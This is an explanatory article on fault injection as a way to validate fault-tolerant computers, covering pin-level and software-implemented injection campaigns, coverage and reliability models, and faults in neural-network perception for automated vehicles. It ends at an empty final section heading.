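# Fault injection as a way of validating dependability, from hardware studies to neural-network perception

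## What is fault injection, and what question does it answer?

Fault injection means deliberately putting faults into a computer system and observing what it does. Engineers developed it for fault-tolerant computers, which have spare parts, checks and recovery routines that should keep a service running when something breaks. *Fault injection for dependability validation* (Arlat, Aguera and colleagues, 1990) proposed injecting physical faults into a working prototype to validate those defences. Researchers have since extended the method to programming mistakes and to neural networks, including those that perceive an automated vehicle's surroundings. In every case, fault injection answers the question of what happens after a given kind of fault has occurred. It does not measure how often such faults occur in the field.

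### Fault, error and failure

Much of the field takes its vocabulary from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be another machine. A *failure* occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of the error. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise. Software engineers often use "error" for what this scheme calls a fault.

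Avižienis, Laprie and Randell (2001), in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, trace the effects of a short circuit in a chip that leaves a connection stuck at one logical value. Suppose the connection is in a car's memory cell that stores the distance to the vehicle ahead, in metres, as an eight-bit binary number, and the bit worth 64 now always reads 0. The stuck bit is the fault. It is dormant while the distance stays below 64 metres, because the bit should be 0 anyway. When the distance grows to 100 metres (64 + 32 + 4), the cell holds 36 instead. That wrong number is the error, and it has not yet affected anything outside the computer. If the program writes a new value of 50 before any routine reads the cell, the error disappears. If the braking routine reads 36 and brakes hard on an open road, the system has failed.

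Many errors never get that far. Intentional or accidental redundancy may stop them, or the program may never use the corrupted data. The same is true of a programmer's mistake. The faulty instruction stays dormant until some input causes it to run, and even then the wrong result may not reach the user.

The three labels also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A chip designer would call the short circuit a failure. Similarly, a camera system that misses a pedestrian has failed at its own task, and its wrong output is an external fault for the software that plans the car's path.

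### Why the faults are artificial

A fault tolerance mechanism is any part of a system meant to detect, mask or recover from errors, such as a parity check on memory or a second processor that repeats a computation. Its *coverage* is the probability that it handles a fault correctly, given that the fault has occurred. Ordinary testing is a poor way to measure coverage, because a working machine produces few errors for the mechanism to handle. A bug in a recovery routine can therefore go unnoticed for years.

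Waiting for natural faults takes too long. Benso and Di Carlo (2011), in *The Art of Fault Injection*, point out that a dependable system may run for years between failures. If a computer suffers one fault every two years, observing 1,000 faults takes 2,000 machine-years. Records from a large fleet shorten the wait, but Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer (1997), in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, describe two problems with them. Field conditions vary so widely that the statistics become doubtful, and engineers struggle to identify the cause of a failure afterwards because crashes are so destructive and errors take so long to appear.

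Another reason to inject faults would hold even if natural faults were common. A component should be tested with the inputs it exists to process, and Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe faults as the specific inputs of fault tolerance mechanisms. More exactly, the mechanism receives an error pattern that the fault and the running program produce together, so a flipped bit that is a hard test under one program can fail to test the mechanism under another.

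### Finding flaws and estimating coverage

Arlat and colleagues distinguish two aims of an injection campaign. *Fault removal* means finding design and implementation mistakes in the mechanisms so that engineers can correct them. Even a single run in which the recovery routine restores the wrong data is useful for this. *Fault forecasting* means estimating how well the mechanisms work, in terms of coverage and two delays: fault dormancy, the time before a fault produces an error, and error latency, the time before a mechanism detects that error.

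The aims call for different faults. According to Benso and Di Carlo, the search for design flaws requires tailored, focused test cases, whereas rating a system's behaviour requires random selection. To search for flaws, Avresky, Arlat and colleagues (1996) represented the mechanism under test as a set of logical assertions. A tester who suspects that a mechanism mishandles a second fault during recovery should inject exactly that, however rare it is. But a percentage computed from such cases would mean very little, since the tester picked them for their difficulty. A random sample gives a usable percentage but may miss the rare combination.

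The forecast becomes useful when an analyst combines it with the rate at which faults occur. In the simplest case, if faults arrive at rate λ and the mechanism has coverage C, unhandled faults arrive at rate λ(1 − C). If one fault occurs every 10,000 hours, a coverage of 0.99 leaves one unhandled fault per million hours, and a coverage of 0.999 leaves one per ten million. So much effort goes into measuring C because this small change in it alters the result tenfold. The injection experiment measures only C, so λ has to come from elsewhere. Hsueh and colleagues therefore list mean time between failures and availability among the quantities that injection cannot provide.

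Arlat and colleagues made this connection for a real machine, the distributed Delta-4 architecture. In research for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, fault injection likewise supplies coverage factors for the risk models of digital control systems in power plants.

### The four sets of an experiment

Arlat and colleagues use four sets, whose initials spell FARM, to describe an injection experiment completely. *F* is the set of faults to inject. *A*, the activations, is the data that exercise the system while the faults are present; most later authors call this the workload. *R*, the readouts, is everything the experimenter records, from final results to exceptions and timings. *M* is the set of measures, such as coverage, that the experimenter computes from the readouts.

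Benso and Di Carlo explain that a fault in *F* is specified by a model (such as a bit flip or a stuck bit), a location and a time. The number of possible faults is the number of models times the number of locations times the number of points in time. One megabyte of memory holds about 8.4 million bits, so with the bit flip as the only model and a run of a billion clock cycles, there are more than 8 × 10¹⁵ possible injections. Experimenters therefore draw a sample, whose size limits the precision of the estimate.

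The sets also constrain one another. If the workload never uses the processor's floating-point unit, injecting faults into that unit's registers wastes runs. A longer workload adds possible injection times, and more detailed readouts slow every run.

### One experiment from start to finish

*Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) describes a set-up that shows the whole cycle. The target was MARS, a distributed real-time computer from the Vienna University of Technology. A MARS node should send correct messages, messages the receiver can recognise as wrong, or nothing. The workload was a control program that keeps a ball rolling along a circular path on a tilting plate, with simulated camera data in place of the real ball. Two nodes ran the program on the same input. The experimenters injected faults into one and left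 the other, the "golden node", undisturbed, while a third node compared their messages.

The team first ran the application for a long time without faults and confirmed that replicated nodes gave identical outputs. Without this check, they could not have attributed a later discrepancy to an injected fault. An experimenter with only one machine can record a fault-free reference run, then repeat the same workload with a fault injected.

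Once injection began, a run continued until the comparator found a discrepancy or the node under test detected an error itself. The comparator then reported the type of error to a workstation and cut the power to the faulty node so that the fault could not affect the next run. When the node restarted, it sent the error record it had saved before shutting down. If it had detected no error, it had no record to send, and its wrong message violated the property under test. The workstation then reloaded the program for the next run.

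The last step is to classify each run. The names vary between studies, but the following classes cover most of what an experimenter can see. The examples again use the car's distance reading, this time with a single temporary bit flip.

| Outcome | What the experimenter observes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Output matches the reference run, with no alarm | The program overwrites the 36 before reading it |
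| Detected | A mechanism signals an error | A parity check on the memory cell fails |
| Tolerated | A mechanism handles the error and service stays correct | The system fetches the value 100 from a second copy |
| Silent data corruption | Output is wrong, with no alarm | The braking routine uses 36 |
| Crash | The program or the machine stops | The flipped bit belongs to an address, and the program reads outside its memory |
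| Timeout | No result arrives before a set deadline | The flipped bit belongs to a loop counter, and the loop runs on |

These classes are harder to separate than they look. Detection is a stage on the way to an outcome, and in the diagram that Arlat and colleagues (1993) use, a detected error can still lead to failure if recovery goes wrong. A run with no visible effect is also ambiguous. The fault may never have become active, in which case the run is irrelevant to estimating how well the mechanisms handle errors. Or the fault may have become active, but the error was still hidden in memory when the observation ended, or an unmonitored mechanism had removed it. The length of the observation also matters, because an alarm that would have come a second later counts as missing. The basic coverage estimate of Arlat and colleagues is therefore pessimistic.

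Silent data corruption deserves the most attention when safety is at stake, because other parts of the system can at least react to a crash.

### Do the injected faults resemble real ones?

A coverage estimate holds for the faults the experimenter injected. Whether it also holds in operation depends on *representativeness*, which Arlat and colleagues (2003) define as the plausibility of the fault model with respect to actual faults. They recommend comparing the errors that injected and actual faults produce instead of the faults themselves. This is sensible because two different physical causes test the mechanism in the same way if they produce the same wrong bits at the same moment.

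Comparing the effects of injected and real faults would be the most convincing check, but data on the effects of real faults are scarce. The alternative is to compare several injection techniques on one system. If the techniques cause similar errors, the experimenter can choose the most convenient one, and if the errors differ, the techniques complement each other. Similar errors are only indirect evidence that the injected faults are realistic, because two techniques can both miss the errors that real faults cause in the field.

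Benso and Di Carlo give two reasons for the popularity of the single bit flip. Radiation upsets were becoming a common cause of failure in ordinary chips, and the flip is convenient because it is the easiest fault to inject. The injector stops the program, changes the bit and lets the program continue. A permanently stuck bit takes more work, because the injector must restore the fault whenever the system writes over it.

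Representativeness matters less for fault removal than for forecasting, because even an implausible fault can expose a real mistake in the recovery code. In forecasting, an unrepresentative set of faults can bias the estimate no matter how many runs the experimenter adds.

### Two methods under one name

The phrase "software fault injection" has two meanings. It can mean using software to imitate the effects of a hardware fault, for example by changing a register or a memory cell, or it can mean putting a realistic programming mistake into the code, for example by deleting a check for an empty list. The survey *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* uses the phrase in the second sense. Less ambiguous names are "software-implemented injection" for the first and "bug injection" for the second.

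The meaning of a fault-injection result depends on whether the injected fault is a temporary bit flip or a bug. A bit flip corrupts one value at one moment, while a bug stays in the program and affects every copy in the same way each time the triggering input arrives. Two identical processors that check each other may therefore catch the flip but miss the bug, because both produce the same wrong answer.

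### Neural networks, and where faults enter them

A neural network passes numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, through a long sequence of simple arithmetic arranged in *layers*. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, the *weights*, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, for instance replacing negative results with zero. The results, called the layer's *activations*, become the inputs of the next layer. This use of the term is unrelated to the activation of a fault. A training program sets the weights by running the network on a large set of labelled examples, the *training data*, and adjusting the weights step by step until the outputs come close to the labels. A neural network that detects objects outputs a list of boxes around the objects in an image, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a score, usually between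 0 and 1. The surrounding software discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold.

The effect of a fault depends on how close the score is to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an error that lowers a score from 0.52 to 0.48 removes a pedestrian from the list, while the same drop from 0.92 to 0.88 leaves the pedestrian on it.

The reference run is also a less reliable standard for learned perception. For the ball-rolling program, the fault-free output was a sound standard of correct service, but a detector can miss a pedestrian even without an injected fault. If it misses the same pedestrian after an injection, the result is classed as "no effect" because it matches the reference run, although both outputs are wrong. Studies of learned perception therefore need a second standard, the objects actually present in the scene.

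Faults can enter such a system in four places. The most traditional is the hardware that stores the weights and does the arithmetic. *FaultGene* (2026), a work on testing automated driving systems, flips bits in the registers of CPUs and GPUs and lets the errors spread through the driving computations. Faults can also enter through the code, when a programmer introduces a bug into the detector's software, or through training. Mislabelled training images or a badly chosen training setting can do damage comparable to a bug's, but the damage is spread across the weights, so there is no faulty line of code to find.

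The third place a fault can occur is the sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of these. Its camera examples include a broken lens, a dirty window and a truncated image. Such faults can give the network incorrect data about the road even when its weights and instructions are intact.

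The last place to inject a fault is the detector's reported output. An experimenter can delete a pedestrian from the detector's list, or add one that does not exist, and watch how the vehicle responds. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this with a framework it describes as "component-agnostic", meaning that it does not matter which component produced the false perception. This approach avoids all the runs in which a flipped bit would have had no effect, and it tests the planning software directly. However, it provides no evidence that a real fault would ever produce that particular output, so the experimenter has to find that evidence by other means.

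## How were fault-tolerant computers first tested with physical faults?

A computer with spare parts outlasts its individual parts only if it detects a fault and switches to a spare correctly. *Reliability Modeling Techniques for Self-Repairing Computer Systems* (Bouricius, Carter and Schneider, 1969) introduced coverage, the probability of a correct switch-over, as a parameter of reliability models.

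A redundant machine's reliability depends heavily on whether it switches over correctly after a fault. Suppose a machine has two units, either of which can do the whole job, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a mission. If the switch-over always works, the machine fails only when both units fail, about once in a million missions. But if the switch-over goes wrong for 1% of first faults, bad switch-overs cause about 20 failures per million missions, compared with one from the loss of both units, because one unit or the other fails in about 2 missions out of 1,000. A third running unit would make this slightly worse, because more units means more faults to handle. Arlat and colleagues state that running out of spares usually poses a risk orders of magnitude smaller than a fault that the mechanisms mishandle.

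Dugan and Trivedi (1989) later refined the coverage parameter in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Faulttolerant Systems*, which included permanent, intermittent and transient errors, as well as events that interfere with a recovery already under way. But a model cannot supply the coverage of a particular machine, which has to be measured. Crouzet and Decouty (1982) were among the first to publish such measurements, for fault detection mechanisms. A campaign of more than 20,000 faults on an aircraft computer followed a year later.

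### Forcing a fault onto a pin

Early experimenters mostly injected faults at the pins, the metal legs that connect a chip to its circuit board. Processors then often consisted of many small chips, so the pins gave access to much of the circuit. Hsueh and colleagues describe two ways of altering the signal at a pin.

An *active probe* touches a chip's pin and adds current until the line reaches the voltage the experimenter wants. It is usually limited to *stuck-at* faults, in which a line stays at logical 0 or 1 regardless of the circuit's output. A probe laid across two pins can also produce a *bridging* fault, a short circuit between neighbouring lines. The pin remains connected to the board, so the forced voltage reaches every other chip on that line. The experimenter has to limit the current because too much destroys the chip.

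To use an *inserted socket*, the experimenter removes the chip, puts a socket on the board and plugs the chip into it. All signals then pass through the injector, which can leave a pin open, hold it at a fixed value, invert its signal, or combine that signal with the one on an adjacent pin or with an earlier signal on the same pin.

Both techniques let the experimenter choose precisely where and when to inject a fault, and they hardly disturb the running program. A hardware timer can trigger the injection, and so can an event, such as a particular address appearing on the bus, the shared lines that carry data between chips.

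Forcing a pin does not guarantee an error. If the injector holds a line at 1 while the circuit is already sending a 1, nothing changes, and the run does not test the detection mechanism. Counting such a run as "not detected" would underrate the mechanism. A current sensor on the injector can identify these runs, because a current flows when the injector pulls a line to 0 while a chip drives it to 1, but almost none flows when the two values match.

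### The FTMP campaign

The Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor (FTMP) was a prototype computer for flight-critical functions. Its designers aimed for at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. It had up to twelve replaceable units, each with a processor and memory. Three processors formed a triad and executed the same instruction on the same clock cycle. Each sent its own copy of the result to the bus, where voting circuits compared the three copies bit by bit. If one processor was faulty, the other two outvoted it, and the software then had to identify the faulty unit and replace it with a spare.

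Lala and Smith (1983), in *Development and evaluation of a Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor (FTMP) computer. Volume 3*, injected 21,055 faults at the pins of one unit of the FTMP, a flight computer. They held signals at 0 or 1, or inverted them, in the processor, memory, bus interfaces and voting circuits. The FTMP detected 17,418 of these faults, or 83%. Lala and Smith estimated that at least 80% of the undetected faults were on unused pins, where they could do no harm. By that estimate, at most about 730 undetected faults were on pins in use, so the FTMP detected at least 96% of the faults on those pins. It identified every detected fault correctly and recovered each time, in a little over one second on average.

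The FTMP had recovered cleanly in earlier tests, but it did not always do so when experimenters injected faults at different pins. After the designers had delivered the machine to NASA's Langley Research Center, Padilla (1991), in *Abnormal Fault-Recovery Characteristics of the Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor*, reported experiments in which it disabled a healthy unit about once in every 500 injected faults. These losses accumulated until the system crashed, after 4,000 to 6,000 faults.

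The cause was timing. Each unit recorded any disagreement it detected on the bus in small registers called error latches. Every 320 milliseconds, the software read these latches one unit at a time, which took 4 to 6 milliseconds. If the faulty unit produced its first error of the cycle near the end of this reading, all the healthy units recorded it, but the software had already read most of their latches and found no errors. It found the error only in the last unit's latch and treated that unit as the only one reporting an error.

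The designers had foreseen that a unit with a Byzantine fault could send misleading information about the others, so the software recorded any unit that alone reported an error and disabled it if it did so again. In the configuration most exposed to the flaw, the critical window lasted about one millisecond per cycle, so the chance of hitting it was 1 in 309. The software would disable the healthy unit only after two such coincidences. Using this and the average duration of a fault, Padilla calculated that it would happen after about 534 injections, which agrees well with what he observed.

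Earlier experimenters had picked a board, a chip and a pin at random to estimate averages such as the mean recovery time. Padilla instead chose control signals that feed many other parts of the circuit, so that each fault caused as many errors as possible, and injected hundreds or thousands of faults at the same point. He also needed a recorder a thousand times faster than the original to see the order in which the software read the latches. With the old equipment, he would have seen healthy units drop out but could hardly have explained why.

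### MESSALINE and the Delta-4 network

In their 1990 paper, Arlat and colleagues turned pin-level injection into a general method, setting requirements for the experiments and defining the measures to compute from them. They also built MESSALINE, a tool that could work on different machines, and applied it to two systems. One was part of a computerised railway interlocking, the equipment that keeps trains off conflicting routes. The other was the communication system of Delta-4, a distributed computer architecture developed in the European ESPRIT research programme.

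MESSALINE used both probes and sockets. According to Hsueh and colleagues, it could inject faults at up to 32 points at once and control how long a fault lasted and how often it recurred. A device at each injection point sensed whether the fault had become active and whether it had produced an error.

The Delta-4 test network had four nodes, each with a host computer that ran the applications and a network attachment controller that handled communication. To survive the loss of a host, Delta-4 ran copies of the same task on several nodes and compared their results. The copies could stay consistent only if they received the same messages in the same order. The atomic multicast protocol, a program in the controllers, therefore had to deliver each message to all members of a group or to none, keep the order the same everywhere, and maintain an agreed list of which nodes belonged to the group.

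The protocol depended on controllers either working correctly or falling silent. Self-checking circuits were supposed to enforce this by removing a faulty node from the network before it could send anything harmful. In every run, the experimenters therefore checked whether these circuits removed the faulty node and whether the other three nodes continued to communicate correctly. The coverage figures below refer to the second check, which is the one that matters to the user.

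Arlat and colleagues carried out almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each. They forced 0 or 1 onto the pins of 86 chips on one node's controller board, up to three pins at a time. Most of the faults were intermittent, which the team considered the most likely kind, and the rest were transient or permanent. The nodes exchanged two types of traffic in various patterns so that faults would occur during different states of controller activity. An automatic test bed ran the experiments and restarted crashed nodes.

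In a typical set of experiments, the current sensors showed that 93% of the faults had become active. The team attributed this share to the intermittent faults and the varied traffic. An intermittent fault comes and goes, so it has several chances to differ from the value on the line. With the sensor readings, the team could compute coverage from the active faults alone.

The team tested two versions of the controller hardware and several releases of the protocol software. The table gives the share of active faults that produced each result.

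| Controller and software | No healthy node lost (coverage) | One healthy node lost | Two lost | All three lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited self-checking, version 2 | 85.02% | 8.73% | 2.80% | 3.45% |
| Limited self-checking, version 2.3 | 90.32% | 7.79% | 1.05% | 0.84% |
| Enhanced self-checking, version 2.5 | 99.55% | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.12% |

The most important finding, shown in the last three columns, is that a fault in one controller could make healthy nodes leave the network along with the faulty one. In the first configuration, about one active fault in 29 took down all four nodes, although the architecture was built to survive the loss of any one of them. Arlat and colleagues therefore had to add losses of multiple nodes to their reliability model.

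The improvement came from changes to both the software and the hardware. Between the first two rows the hardware stayed the same, so the rise from 85.02% to 90.32% came from the software, which the team debugged with the help of the injection results. The rise to 99.55% came mainly from the hardware, since software version 2.5 gave much the same results as version 2.3 in some partial tests on the old controller. In *Experimental evaluation of the fault tolerance of an atomic multicast system*, Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) had concluded from the early tests that the self-checking circuits performed poorly, especially on the main board, and that this justified an enhanced controller with duplicated circuitry, in which two copies of a circuit do the same work and a disagreement between them reveals an error.

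With the enhanced controller, the network failed to tolerate the fault in 18 of the 4,019 experiments where a fault was active. Of these 18 faults, 13 removed one healthy node and 5 removed all three, which correspond to the percentages in the table. Because coverage was estimated from a sample, it has 95% confidence limits of 99.34% and 99.70%.

### From coverage to reliability

Arlat and colleagues used a *Markov model* to find out how long the network would run, since this can't be determined from the 99.55% coverage alone. A Markov model lists the states a system can be in and gives a rate for each possible move between them. Each rate depends only on the present state. Their model of Delta-4 had four states: all four nodes working, one node out, two nodes out, and network failure because more than two nodes are out. Each node fails at rate λ, and technicians repair nodes at rate μ.

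A share *h* of all node faults strike the host computer and the remaining 1 − *h* strike the controller. The model treats coverage of host faults as perfect, because a majority vote among the copies of a task should catch their errors. That leaves the controller faults as the ones that can spread. On the pessimistic assumption that the network fails whenever a fault removes even one healthy node, and with the repair terms neglected, the result is

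network failure rate ÷ λ ≈ 4(1 − *h*)(1 − *C*).

Four nodes produce faults at a total rate of 4λ. A share 1 − *h* of these faults strike a controller, and the network fails to contain a share 1 − *C* of those. With *h* = 0.9 and 1 − *C* = 0.0045, the network's failure rate is 4 × 0.1 × 0.0045 × λ = 0.0018λ. Its mean time to first failure is therefore 1/0.0018, or roughly 550, times that of a single node. Arlat and colleagues reported about 500.

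Arlat and colleagues' optimistic estimate of the gain was 2,000. It assumes that the network can keep running on two nodes, so it survives a fault that takes out the node where it occurs and one healthy node. Only the 0.12% of faults that removed more than one healthy node then cause immediate failure, and 4 × 0.1 × 0.0012 = 0.00048 corresponds to a gain of about 2,100. The fourfold difference between the estimates of 500 and 2,000 comes entirely from how one counts 13 experiments. They warned that more complex configurations might not survive the loss of two nodes, so 500 is the safer number to quote.

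When the team put the confidence limits for the percentages into the model, the pessimistic gain ranged from 400 to 800 and the optimistic gain from 800 to 4,000. The optimistic range is wider because it depends on only five observed events. Despite this uncertainty, the redesign was clearly an improvement, since the same simplified formulas give the first configuration a gain of only 17 to 40.

The neglected repair terms cover the case where more nodes fail before the first is repaired. With perfect coverage, the network would fail only after three nodes had failed this way, at a relative rate of about 4 × 3 × 2 × (λ/μ)². If repair is a thousand times faster than failure, this rate is 0.000024, less than a seventieth of the 0.0018 that imperfect coverage causes. Delta-4 therefore gained a great deal from better fault containment and would have gained little from better maintenance.

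The speed of the recovery mechanism matters even less for a system like this. Arlat and colleagues showed that a slow mechanism effectively lowers coverage by the probability that a second fault arrives while it is handling the first. If recovery takes one second and faults arrive once every 10,000 hours, coverage falls by about 3 in 100 million. They concluded that experimenters should concentrate on whether the mechanism eventually handles the fault.

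Some of the model's inputs did not come from the injection experiments, and the results are sensitive to them. The value *h* = 0.9 was assumed. At 0.8, twice as many faults would strike the controllers and the gain would be halved, although Arlat and colleagues found that the comparison between configurations changed little for values up to 0.95. The model also assumes perfect coverage of host faults, which is a strong assumption because hosts account for nine faults in ten. If the vote missed only 0.05% of host faults, this would add 4 × 0.9 × 0.0005 = 0.0018 to the pessimistic failure rate, doubling it. The campaign injected no faults into hosts, so the 99.55% coverage figure is not evidence about host faults.

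The model also gives only the ratio of the network's average time to failure to a single node's. A gain of 500 means five million hours for the network if a node lasts 10,000 hours on average, but only 500,000 if a node lasts 1,000. Fault injection cannot supply the node's failure rate, because the experimenter causes every fault. Palumbo and Finelli (1987), in *A Technique for Evaluating the Application of the Pin-Level Stuck-At Fault Model*, assumed that processor failure rates for their NASA models could come from a handbook, MIL-HDBK-217D.

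Flight-critical computers are much harder to validate than Delta-4. One of Palumbo and Finelli's examples is a computer with four processors that each fail once in 20,000 hours. The chance that at least one fails during a ten-hour mission is about 0.002. To keep the whole computer's failure probability below one in a billion, the share of mishandled faults must stay below one in two million, even if nothing else causes a failure. Palumbo and Finelli set a stricter requirement of coverage above 0.9999999, or fewer than one mishandled fault in ten million trials. At Delta-4's pace of five minutes per experiment, ten million trials would take 95 years.

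They concluded that fault injection would most likely not be used to obtain this parameter. They expected it to supply the recovery time instead, which an analyst needs to know only to within a factor of ten. This is reasonable, but it leaves the more sensitive parameter without a direct measurement. The Padilla experiments show the danger, since a machine with the same one-in-a-billion goal mishandled roughly one in 500 injected faults.

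### Faults at the pins and faults inside the chip

All of these figures also depend on whether a forced pin behaves like a defect inside the chip. This is plausible for small chips, because each pin is only a step or two from the transistors. In a chip with thousands of logic gates, the effect of an internal defect may pass through many circuits before it reaches a pin, and by then it may not resemble a line stuck at one value. Injecting a fault at the pin also bypasses those circuits, so it cannot measure how long an error takes to reach the pin.

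Palumbo and Finelli could not reach inside a large chip, so they tested this on a Bendix BDX-930 processor, which consisted of about 100 small chips. They drew an imaginary boundary around the processor and treated the 48 signals crossing it as the pins of a virtual microprocessor. Faults on the small chips inside counted as internal faults, and faults on the boundary signals counted as pin-level faults. While the processor ran a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, they injected 112 faults inside and 24 at the boundary and compared the errors that appeared on the 48 signals.

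In the runs that produced errors, only about 5% of the observations on individual pins showed a signal stuck at one value. Usually the signal kept changing but was wrong now and then. Palumbo and Finelli therefore used a statistical test to judge whether internal and pin-level faults could have produced the same pattern of irregular errors, based on how long the errors lasted and the time between them. They counted a comparison as good if the test found a difference on no more than 10% of the pins.

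The results varied with the pin and the feature. For a stuck-at fault on one data line, fewer than 25% of the comparisons failed to meet this standard for the time between errors, but about 55% failed for the duration of errors. For one address line, fewer than 15% failed for either feature.

The agreement may partly be an artifact of the set-up. Of the 80 internal faults that produced errors, 34 made the processor jump out of its program and 30 threw off its timing by one or more clock cycles. A processor that has jumped out of a short program runs whatever is in the rest of memory, so its errors look much alike regardless of the original fault. A longer program, or one in read-only memory, might have given different results. Palumbo and Finelli judged that pin-level faults could represent the large class of faults that crash a processor. They had serious doubts about relying on them for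 highly reliable systems, which need accurate fault models, and wanted further experiments first.

As chips came to hold more circuitry, their pins gave access to a smaller share of it. Experimenters turned to heavy-ion radiation and electromagnetic interference, which disturb circuits without direct contact, and later used the MARS computer to compare these techniques with pin-level and software-implemented injection.

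## Can software imitate hardware faults faithfully?

Software-implemented injection avoids the need to inject faults at the pins, since a program can write a wrong value directly to a register or memory cell. Czeck, Siewiorek and Segall (1987), in *Software-Implemented Fault Insertion*, tried this on the FTMP because attaching probes took a lot of time and because Lala and Smith had found that a unit could malfunction just from having the test equipment attached.

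Eleven years later, Carreira and Silva (1998) wrote in *Why do Some (weird) People Inject Faults?* that the speed and complexity of new processors made special injection hardware very difficult or even impossible to design. A simulator of the whole machine would give fine control, but most companies did not have the time to build one. A software injector costs little and is easy to move between machines. It can also repeat an injection exactly, so an engineer who has corrected a recovery routine can test it against the same fault.

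### From the trigger to the result

*A Fault Injection Environment for Microprocessor-based Boards*, by Benso, Prinetto and colleagues, describes a tool that specifies each fault by a time, a location and a mask. The time is the number of instructions the program has executed, and the location is a register or a memory address. The mask is a row of bits with a 1 wherever the injector should flip a bit. For example, if a memory cell in a car holds the distance 100, or 01100100 in binary, the mask 01000000 changes it to 00100100, which is 36.

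A separate host computer first loads a clean copy of the program onto the board under test, so that no damage remains from the previous run. The program then runs in trace mode, a debugging feature in which the processor pauses after every instruction to execute a short routine. This routine counts the instructions and flips the bit when the count reaches the chosen time. It then keeps counting as the program continues, and stops the run if the count exceeds a set limit. If the program finishes without an alarm, the host compares its results with those of the reference run.

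Benso and colleagues injected 30,000 faults into each of three small programs. The campaigns took 20 to 22 times as long as the same number of undisturbed runs. The slow serial link to the host took up about 80% of that time, but even without it the campaigns would have taken about four times as long as the undisturbed runs. Their tool can therefore show whether a program computes the right result, but not whether it would have met its deadlines.

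Hsueh and colleagues compare other ways to trigger an injection. A timer is the simplest and requires no change to the program, but it injects the fault during whatever instruction is running, so the effects are unpredictable. A trap is a special instruction that transfers control to the injector when the program reaches a chosen point. The experimenter can also add the injection code to the program. Many modern processors have debugging circuits that can interrupt a program when it uses a particular address, so neither traps nor added code is needed.

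All these triggers act during execution. The experimenter can instead alter the program's instructions or data before the machine loads them. No injector then runs alongside the workload to disturb its timing, but the experimenter cannot choose when the fault occurs. The fault is present from the start and stays unless the program overwrites it, so this method suits permanent faults better than brief disturbances in the middle of a computation.

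### Five tools

In *Fault Injection Experiments Using FIAT*, Barton, Czeck and colleagues (1990) corrupted the memory images of programs, which contain both instructions and data. They exhaustively injected three types of fault into various locations in two applications, which they ran with several data values and sizes. Their tool, FIAT, could also imitate various distributed computer architectures.

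FERRARI, from the University of Texas at Austin, used traps to imitate temporary and permanent low-level hardware faults, such as errors on address and data lines. In experiments on Sun workstations, the machine's detection rate depended strongly on the type of fault. It was highest for faults in the program's own memory, but Hsueh and colleagues attribute this mainly to traps inside loops, where the injector repeated the fault on every pass. A high detection rate can therefore result from the injector's design as much as from the quality of the machine's checks.

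The Texas group also tried to base the injected errors on simulated faults inside the chip. According to the Computer Engineering Research Center's *System evaluation using fault and error injection*, its EMAX program simulates faults in a processor's gates and switches and records the wrong outputs they cause. An analyst can then derive a sequence of instructions that produces the same outputs, and FERRARI or a similar tool can inject it.

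Tsai and Iyer's *FTAPE* added a controllable workload. The tool measured how heavily the workload used the processor, memory and disks, and could inject faults wherever activity was highest. To corrupt a register, it waited until the operating system suspended the program, altered the saved copy of the register and put it back. For a disk fault, it set an error flag in the driver software so that the next request appeared to fail.

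When Tsai and Iyer injected disk faults into a Tandem Integrity S2, a commercial fault-tolerant computer, the results depended strongly on the workload. Going from light to heavy disk use raised the number of detected errors per injected fault from 0.295 to 0.650, and the delay caused by the faults from 7% to 113% of the normal running time. To exclude the injector's own overhead, they repeated each run with a mask of zeros, so that the injector did all its usual work without changing any bits.

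DOCTOR, from the University of Michigan, added faults in network communication. It used a timer to trigger memory faults and traps to trigger temporary processor faults, and it altered instructions during compilation to imitate permanent processor faults. Its developers used it on a distributed real-time system to study the effects of occasionally losing messages between neighbouring nodes.

Xception, a tool from the University of Coimbra in Portugal, used the processor's own debugging circuits to trigger faults. Without changing the program, it could inject a fault when the program fetched an instruction from a chosen address, or read or wrote data there. These triggers also made the experiments reproducible. On a parallel computer with PowerPC 601 processors, up to 73% of the faults in certain functional units led to wrong results that no mechanism detected.

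### What software cannot reach

Of the three weaknesses of software injection that Hsueh and colleagues list, the most basic is that software can change only the parts of a machine that it can address, such as the registers a programmer uses. It cannot change the circuits that add numbers or the processor's hidden internal registers. Another weakness is that an injector running on the target machine takes time from the workload and may alter the structure of its program.

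The third limitation is coarse timing. This hardly matters for a wrong bit that sits in memory for minutes before the program reads it, but an error on a bus or inside the processor can spread within a few clock cycles, and a software injector may miss or distort that spread. Adding hardware monitors improves the timing but brings back some of the cost and inflexibility that software injection was supposed to avoid.

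Czeck and colleagues ran an early test of how much such weaknesses matter. They assumed that a hardware fault would appear as an error in a task's output. Their software therefore made an FTMP processor send a wrong word, trapped it in an endless loop so that it sent nothing, or wrote bad data into one of three copies of the memory. They then compared the machine's responses with those from earlier pin-level experiments.

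The detection times showed no correlation. A fault at a pin has to produce an error before the voting circuits can detect it, while the software created the error immediately. The time needed to identify the faulty unit also differed greatly, because it depends on the pattern of errors. Only the time needed to replace the unit was comparable. This is the least demanding test, since by then the faulty unit has been identified and the machine does much the same work whatever the original fault was.

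Czeck and colleagues nevertheless concluded that software injection could emulate hardware injection and was easier to perform and automate. Their timing data support the emulation claim for the final stage of recovery but not for detection. They argued more convincingly that software may be better at provoking specific responses. For example, an experimenter can easily program a unit to send misleading information, whereas a probe may never produce that behaviour.

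### Four techniques on the MARS computer

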